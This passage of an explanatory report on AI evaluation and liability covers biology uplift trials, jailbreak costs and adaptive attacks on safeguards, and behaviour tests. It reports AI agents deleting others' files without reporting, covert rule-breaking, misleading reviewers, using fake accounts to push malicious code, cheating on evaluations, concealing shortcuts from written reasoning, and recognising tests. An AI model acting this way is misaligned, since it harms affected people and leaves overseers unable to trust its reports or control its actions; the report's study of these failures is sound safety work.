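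*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that social scientists use. Different tests of the same ability should give similar results, and they should agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities. If a model's virology scores rise exactly in step with its law and chess scores, the virology exam may be measuring general ability or skill at taking exams.

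Neither check would show whether a high score means that a beginner could do more in a laboratory with the model's help. Testing that requires having beginners attempt laboratory work.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

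The participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them a list of materials, some of them useless. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

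Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

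The trial's chief weakness is that completion rates were so low that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completion. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but fairly good evidence that AI did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks.

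That result is still striking, because models were already beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In the chat logs from the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. This may help explain why the two kinds of test gave different results. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it. Hong and colleagues, citing sources that include the 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write that researchers have seldom studied whether high benchmark scores lead to better work in the laboratory.

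The trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and simplified tasks that a terrorist would not have. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined criminal might also persist for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

The trial also doesn't show what later models can do. Most of the models tested date from the first half of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. Both findings can be right because they concern different models. A developer could not defend the release of a 2026 model by citing this trial, though the same method would provide excellent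 evidence if anyone could repeat it before each release. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, when the companies already had newer models.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2

Companies therefore have to decide with less evidence. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons capabilities. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

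*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence from the system card, in which Anthropic reports its tests. Teams that included experts used the model on design problems, one about bacteriophages and another about rare earths, and graders marked the teams' reports. Bacteriophages infect bacteria, not people, so testers can presumably study the design of a new biological agent without anyone designing a weapon.

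Some of the results look alarming. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, was 8.4 days. 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant, overestimated how new its ideas were, and misjudged which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running computations but had poor judgment. Its poor judgment is a sensible reason to think it cannot replace a rare expert, who is valuable largely for knowing which ideas will work.

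The evidence has gaps, however. The time savings are people's guesses about what they could have done without the model, whereas Hong and colleagues had a control group. Graders assigned the feasibility scores by reading reports, and nobody tried to build anything. The teams also had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, so a group with a smoother setup might have got more out of the model.

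Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not explained how high the numbers would have to go, and describes such decisions as ultimately "a function of vibes", though usually good ones. A more serious concern is that Mowshowitz is not convinced this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in advance. Each model could do a little better than the last until somebody finds a way around the remaining weaknesses.

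Suppose a project has five steps, and a team using the model has a 90 per cent chance of success at four of them and a 5 per cent chance at the other. The team's chance of completing the whole project is about 3 per cent. If someone raises the weak step to 90 per cent, perhaps by adding a better tool after release, that chance rises to 59 per cent. An evaluation that scored only finished projects would have given almost no warning of this jump.

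One remedy is to track the weak steps separately. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model has removed particular bottlenecks. It notes that Anthropic already adds protections before a model clearly crosses the higher threshold. The November release fits that pattern. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as having strong biology safeguards, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. The release therefore depended on both the safeguards and the judgment about CB-2.

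Anthropic's earlier judgments show how uncertain the threshold is. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It made the same decision about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In September it reported that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had "considered disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but a court comparing these decisions would first have to work out whether Anthropic used the same threshold for all of them.

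### Capability evaluation on the five questions

Capability evaluations measure what they are meant to measure better in some fields than in others. Hacking tests do this fairly well because breaking into a realistic copy of a computer system is much like breaking into the original. Written biology exams are poor evidence of what novices could do with a model's help. Laboratory trials provide much better evidence, but so far they are too slow to guide release decisions.

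Capability findings are not consistently reproducible. In June 2026 METR's outside tests were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5 remained well below its engineers at AI research. By November the outside evidence was harder to reconcile with the company's position. Anthropic had reported in September that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development, but Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up the company's research by about 1.9 times, and possibly 3 times. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared its threshold for automated research crossed. A modest difference in measurement can change that decision when a model is close to a threshold, so outside checks are more reassuring when it is far below.

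Error rates get the lowest mark because nobody knows them. To find out how often a biology test misses a dangerous model, researchers would need models already known to be dangerous. They could instead train models to conceal a harmless skill and count how often testers find it. This would measure how good the testers are, but not whether the threat model or the threshold is right.

Prediction is nearly as weak for biological weapons, because there is no series of real attacks to compare the scores with. For hacking, a record of real attacks is beginning to form, including the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluation awareness could make predictions unreliable in either field.

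Companies broadly agree on which dangers to test for but not on what to compare a model with. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, OpenAI's framework measures how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, while Meta's measures how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A new model that is no better than its rivals could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Meta's. Meta's comparison is closer to the legal test of causation, since a criminal might have managed just as well with another company's model. OpenAI's is more cautious, because if every company used Meta's, each could argue that its rivals' models were just as useful to an attacker, and none would have to add safeguards.

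## Red-teaming of safeguards against misuse

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can still release the model if it uses safeguards to prevent misuse, as Anthropic set out to do with Fable 5.2. Whether such a release is careful depends on how well the safeguards work, which developers test mainly by paying or inviting people to try to break them.

### What red-teamers attack

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write ransomware. In a well-protected system, a filter (usually a smaller AI model) checks the request first. The main model is trained to refuse such requests, and another filter checks its answer before the user sees it. Later, the company may notice that the user keeps making such requests and close the account. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as high-risk.

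Filters miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. A programmer with a routine bug may therefore get an answer from a weaker model. A developer could stop nearly all misuse by blocking nearly everything, so a good red-team result means little without a count of the ordinary requests the safeguards also block.

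A jailbreak is a technique that gets past the safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a few, while a universal one works for a wide range of harmful requests, so a criminal who has it can keep using it.

Some red-teamers work for governments. Xander Davies leads a team of them at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the team sent thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, until it gave them a recipe. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, has tested Fable 5's safeguards. Companies also attack their own models, increasingly with software that generates the attacks, and some pay bounties to outsiders who report a jailbreak.

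### Two ways to keep score

The simpler measure is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of this rate across models often have no sound basis. Researchers use different harmful requests, different judges of what counts as a success and different ways of counting. If 3 per cent of single attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, an attacker who may try 50 times has a 78 per cent chance of at least one success. One team could therefore report 3 per cent and another 78 per cent for the same safeguard. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such figures to judging two drugs by the two-year survival rate for one and the three-year rate for the other.

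OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in its own set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure how well either model would resist attacks that OpenAI had not thought of.

The other measure is the time or money an attacker needs to find a jailbreak. It is more useful for judging risk, because many criminals will give up if the search takes too long. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the time or money needed, for the research group FAR.AI. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random in 1,000 ways. They tried the combinations on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests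 in at least one field.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testing in July 2026 found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at a cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The testing found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper estimates that finding one for either model with the same method, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

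These prices are for an attacker with no skill. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations from the same techniques, 77 per cent were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6 per cent of the random combinations, and 46 per cent were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 2 per cent. The red-teamer still found none for the other two models.

The automated graders that scored the answers also affected the results. Timm and colleagues checked them against 600 human-labelled answers. The graders wrongly counted only 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6 per cent of successful attacks overall and 33 per cent in biology. If those misses were evenly spread, a biology jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67 per cent and would not count as universal. The finding of no universal jailbreaks therefore deserves some caution,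 especially in biology.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety research at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Shah has a point, since the human labellers checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but were not weapons experts and did not establish that the instructions would work. Even so, a developer whose safeguards can be bypassed for $58 would struggle to present them as a serious obstacle.

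### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which take more resources but work better against strong defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that omission matters. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to beat each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user.

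Nasr and colleagues achieved attack success rates above 90 per cent against most of the defences, though most of the inventors had reported rates near zero. One defence repeats the user's instructions after any outside text so that the model keeps track of them. A fixed set of attacks beat it as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an adaptive search beat it more than 95 per cent of the time. For another defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. A filter called PIGuard did somewhat better than most but still failed against 71 per cent of attacks.

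Attackers also do better when they know how a defence works. An automated search beat a defence called MELON 76 per cent of the time without any information about its design, and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of it. People did better than the automated search in an online competition that Nasr and colleagues held with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tasks, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

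The study shows that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of old attacks is very weak evidence that a defence is secure. If a developer offered a court nothing better, any expert witness who had read the study could challenge it. The study does not show that criminals can beat commercial chatbots' safeguards nine times out of ten. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and in some tests they could see how confident a filter was, which a criminal usually can't. The defences were mostly academic, and the team tested each one separately, without a company watching for suspicious accounts.

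Commercial models show a similar gap. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 combinations in the FAR.AI tests, yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

### How long safeguards hold

AISI has the longest public record of attacking companies' actual products. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new technique. AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort and expects a novice would need far longer.

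The 40-fold figure comes from only two systems and one of the best-defended kinds of misuse, so it doesn't establish a general trend. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the biological safeguards took five hours to beat, while safeguards against other harmful requests took 10 minutes. Models with published weights were much easier to break. AISI also found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, but companies that spent more on safeguards had better ones. These findings are useful to a court because they suggest that weak safeguards usually reflect a company's choices rather than a limit of the technology.

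However, AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Results from 2026 are mixed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in January without a universal jailbreak. In February AISI published an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems using only their replies. In April its experts jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. In June Anthropic disclosed that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

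These times are not directly comparable, because the attackers, the requests and the definition of success all varied. Six hours against cyber safeguards may be a better or worse result than seven against biological ones. The times still show that a defence can look very strong one month and much weaker the next, even if the developer has changed nothing.

### What a red-team report can prove

A red-team report can show that a developer worked on its safeguards and that attackers now need more skill, time or money, but not that the safeguards are secure. In Nasr and colleagues' account, a good evaluation is one in which the evaluators try as hard as they can to break the defence and fail, but even then the next attacker may try something new.

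How much a failed attack reveals about a system depends on the attacker. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this with probabilities. Suppose an attack breaks 90 per cent of weak systems and 10 per cent of strong ones. If it fails against a new system, the odds that the system is strong rise ninefold. If it breaks 90 per cent of both kinds, a failure reveals nothing about which kind the system is. Kaur therefore considers the attack success rate the wrong measure of a test's value. The same reasoning applies to AISI's record. Its experts break every system, so a break alone is uninformative, and the hours it took distinguish one system from another.

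Proof of effort may be enough to defend against a negligence claim. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A developer with layered filters and a record of fixing the flaws its red-teamers found would do well under that approach, even if someone eventually got past the safeguards. The same record would help much less against a deception claim.

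Poor red-teaming results are easier to use in court than good ones. FAR.AI's *Minimal Standard*, published with its leaderboard, covers only attacks that developers can stop with publicly described defences already in use at other companies. Timm and colleagues stress that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure. But failing it is good evidence that the developer omitted an affordable precaution, and a court may give weight to the fact that competitors were already taking it.

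How much time, money and skill a jailbreak takes also bears on causation. Suppose the criminal who wrote the computer worm was a teenager who spent an afternoon and $60 finding a way past the filters. Better safeguards would probably have stopped the attack, or at least sent the teenager to another company's model. If a skilled team with months to spare wrote the worm instead, the developer can argue that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped them.

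### When the developer knows of a weakness

Once someone has reported a jailbreak, the developer can hardly argue that a crime committed with it was unforeseeable. It is harder to say how quickly the developer must act, and the first major dispute over this arose in June 2026.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. CNAS reports that Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. It also trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but flags more harmless coding requests.

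If a criminal had used the technique before Anthropic fixed it and the victims had sued, they could probably have proved foreseeability easily, even without the report from Amazon. Anthropic has said that it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, and that it expects people to find some in its own models. Courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact method. But if general awareness of jailbreaks is enough, nearly all misuse is foreseeable, and the case depends on breach and causation.

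A specific report matters most for breach, because it changes the calculation in the Hand formula. For example, a fix might cost $2 million, including business lost to false alarms, and lower the chance of an attack that would cause $500 million in harm by 1 percentage point. It would then reduce expected harm by $5 million, so a reasonable developer would make it. But if criminals could get the same help elsewhere, the fix would hardly lower the chance of an attack, and the developer could reasonably leave the weakness unfixed for a while.

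Anthropic made much the same argument about Fable 5. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, victims would also struggle to prove causation. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, in a dispute about its own product, and CNAS wrote in late June that the severity of the jailbreak was still contested.

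Part of the trouble was that no agreed severity scale existed. In July Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4, developed with partners in its cybersecurity programme. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily a criminal could find out about it. The first two scores roughly indicate how much damage a jailbreak could do, and the last two how likely someone is to use it, so a court could fairly easily use them in the Hand formula. The court might still hesitate to adopt a scale written by companies whose own models would be graded on it.

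Holding developers liable for known weaknesses could also give them an incentive not to look for any. The objective standard of negligence limits this incentive, since failing to look is a poor defense when anyone can find a jailbreak for $58. The incentive is stronger for weaknesses that only a determined expert would find, which are also the ones developers most need to know about.

### How mature red-teaming is

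Red-teaming does best on whether a test measures what it is supposed to, because a red-teamer who tries to get past a filter is doing what a criminal would do. However, AISI cautions that a model's willingness to answer does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. FAR.AI's prices also reflect how hard a jailbreak is to find, not the chance that a company would notice someone searching for one and close their account.

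Others can usually confirm a successful attack easily by running the same prompts while the weakness remains. Failures to find a jailbreak are much less repeatable, as GPT-5.6 Sol's record shows. Researchers can also measure how often a grader misjudges an answer, but nobody knows how often a competent red team misses a jailbreak that a criminal would find.

Red-team results quickly become less reliable as predictions, partly because new attacks emerge. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, its software and its users change. There is also little public data on how long real criminals persist or how many switch to a weaker model, so nobody can convert a result such as seven hours of expert effort into a probability of misuse.

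Practitioners agree that they should attack their own safeguards and that layered safeguards work better than a single filter, but they have not agreed on a method or a passing score. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced a shared jailbreak benchmark, but only as version 0.5. The term "universal jailbreak" also has no fixed meaning. FAR.AI requires success on more than three-quarters of requests in one field, while AISI looks for answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Two experts could therefore agree on every prompt and reply in a test but disagree about whether the model failed.

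## Tests of model behaviour and the effect of alignment training

Filters and refusals protect against deliberate misuse, but they do little about an agent that deletes a customer's records while following an innocent instruction, or a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions. A liability claim for such harm depends on how the model tends to behave, whether its developer knew, and what the developer did about it. Developers learn how a model tends to behave through behaviour tests, and they mainly use alignment training to improve the results.

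### How a behaviour test works

Testers write scenarios in which the model can finish its task by doing something it shouldn't. Faisal (2026) describes one from the security company Gray Swan in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, where an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

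A model's behaviour varies from one run to the next, so the tester repeats the scenario many times. A grader, usually another AI model, then reads the transcripts, which record everything the agent wrote and did. If the agent deleted the file in 4 runs out of 50, its deletion rate is 8 per cent.

The tester designed the scenario to tempt the agent, so the 8 per cent rate doesn't mean the agent will misbehave that often in its real work. If the storage had contained plenty of junk, nearly any agent would have passed. The rate is more useful for comparing two models on the same scenarios, or one model before and after training.

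Deception is harder to grade than an action such as deleting a file, because a false statement may be an honest mistake. The tester has to establish that the model could have given the right answer, for example by asking the question neutrally and then again with some pressure to answer differently. This distinction might matter less to a court than to a researcher, because negligence concerns the developer's care, and a team whose file is deleted suffers the same loss whether the agent was deceptive or made a mistake.

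Some behaviour tests have lacked scientific rigour. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 AISI report on tests for scheming, a model's secret pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. AISI wrote that many of these tests "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack hypotheses and control conditions. In the storage scenario, a control might be the same task with an explicit instruction to leave other teams' files alone. If the agent then stopped deleting the files, a vague instruction probably caused the original deletions. If it kept deleting them, the developer would have a more serious problem.

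### How developers train models to behave

Developers usually combine several kinds of alignment training. Learning from human feedback starts with people picking the better answer from each of many pairs. The developer trains a scoring model to predict their choices, then adjusts the main model so that its answers score highly. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers now give much of this work to another AI model, which compares answers according to written instructions.

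Developers can also train a model on written principles. They write down how the model should behave and why, then train the model itself to apply the document, for instance by rewarding it for working out which principle covers a request before it acts.

All these methods can go wrong if the scores reward the wrong thing. If people prefer confident answers, the model learns to sound confident even when it is wrong. If an automatic check passes code that only looks finished, the model learns to write code like that. Exploiting a score like this is called reward hacking. It may spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

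Developers mostly check whether alignment training worked by running more behaviour tests. If the tests resemble the training too closely, a good score may show only that the model has learned those scenarios. Careful researchers therefore keep some tests out of the training.

### Training against covert actions

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research tried to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They wrote a short set of principles against such behaviour and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about the principles before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from the training tasks.

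The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. At these rates, o3 would take about 40 covert actions in 10,000 test runs, down from 1,300.

Part of the apparent improvement may be due to evaluation awareness. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment. Schoen and colleagues intervened on this reasoning and found that the models took fewer covert actions when they recognised the test and more when they didn't. They could not rule out that this recognition explained some of the fall in covert actions.

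How much this doubt matters to a court depends on what the developer used the result for. If only half of the improvement carried over to real work, the training would still be a fairly cheap way to prevent a good deal of misbehaviour, and a developer that omitted it would have trouble defending itself under the Hand formula. But the doubt would be damaging if the developer had relied on the training to justify omitting another precaution, such as a system that monitors agents and stops them when they misbehave.

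### Ten failures in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do alignment research on ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination, privacy violations, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, they picked a small model with published weights and roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

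Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. An agent read the existing research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was based on the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved on each benchmark:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

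A model that stands by the truth 60 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards has closed a quarter of the gap to 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the shares of the gap closed with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall. This made it harder for an agent to win by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

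For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly all also appeared in conversations of one to five turns with an automated auditor. Chen and colleagues discarded any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

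The failures became less common but did not disappear. In two sycophancy runs with the full set-up, for example, the agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI-written method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts.

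For liability, the cost may matter more than who won. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours would cost under $1,000, plus the computing for training. Fixing a frontier model costs far more than fixing a tiny one. But if the cost of reducing a known failure keeps falling, the burden of precaution in the Hand formula falls too, and a developer will find it harder to justify not addressing the failure.

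In a test closer to a frontier developer's problem, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the model's score on an audit of all ten failures to 65 per cent. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

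Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plan. The researchers' monitor detected no cheating behind any of the methods they reported as winners.

### Failures that nobody has listed

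The agents could improve a model only because someone had already built tests for each failure. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may have no benchmark because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Other failures may emerge only after an agent has been working for days, so a 30-minute experiment can't reproduce them.

The hidden benchmarks don't show whether fixing one failure prevents others, because each measured the same failure that the agents were trying to fix. A model that has learned to resist one kind of flattery may well resist another, but that doesn't mean it will leave other people's files alone. Even improving on other tests of the same failure took some variety in training, since training against a single benchmark did not produce a general improvement. Fixing one failure can also make another worse, so the Opus 4.8 experiment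 rejected any method that worsened another of the ten failures.

Researchers may also believe they have solved a problem when they haven't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that automated alignment research could contain systematic mistakes that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. A developer could then release a misaligned model in good faith, with many encouraging results.

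In a negligence case, that file might protect the developer if nobody could have foreseen the failure. But the claimant generally has to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, and many people have warned that agents take harmful shortcuts.

### When a model recognises the test

In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions until it ended. An AI model may similarly recognise a safety test and behave better during it, even if nobody intended this. Its training data include a great deal of writing about AI tests, and some test scenarios are not hard to recognise, such as an invented company whose emails contain an implausibly convenient secret.

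A dispute between Anthropic and AISI shows how difficult it is to tell good behaviour from behaviour produced for a test. In late July 2026, AISI was testing how well models could hack when they had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs. In one, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

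Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether this is because the newer models were trained better or because they are better at recognising an evaluation. The reason would matter a great deal to anyone suing over one of the newer models, because better training would mean the developer had fixed the fault, while a model that had only recognised the evaluation might still have the fault in deployment.

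Awareness of being tested may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the four earlier incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to real computers. A model may attack targets more freely if it believes they are simulated. The same belief could therefore make a hacking exercise overstate how dangerous a model is in use and a test of honesty understate it.

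Researchers try to reduce the problem by making scenarios more realistic and by checking whether the model mentions a test in its reasoning. In some experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that made a model more aware of being evaluated. Checks of a model's reasoning can miss awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

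### Cheating, and what models write about it

A model can also spoil a test by cheating. In July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which describes cheating in its hacking evaluations, where the model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI counts going outside the scope of the task or breaking an explicit rule as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

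All five models AISI tested, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked the machine they were running on or probed the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, a setup error by AISI had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

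More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI infers that the details of training, including alignment training, have a large effect on cheating. Like its finding about safeguards, this matters in court because a developer could hardly have avoided cheating if it came automatically with ability.

Cheating also damages capability evaluations, because a model that looks up the answer seems more capable than it is. NIST, the US standards agency, found agents solving benchmark tasks with information they were not supposed to have. AISI reads transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated its published results, but this is slow. AISI also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

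Asking a model whether it has cheated doesn't work well. The models AISI questioned did not reliably admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but the models often took the forbidden step without writing about it. In other runs, a model considered whether the step would be cheating and then took it.

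A developer's mistake can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model avoided the penalty by no longer writing about its shortcuts, while continuing to take them.

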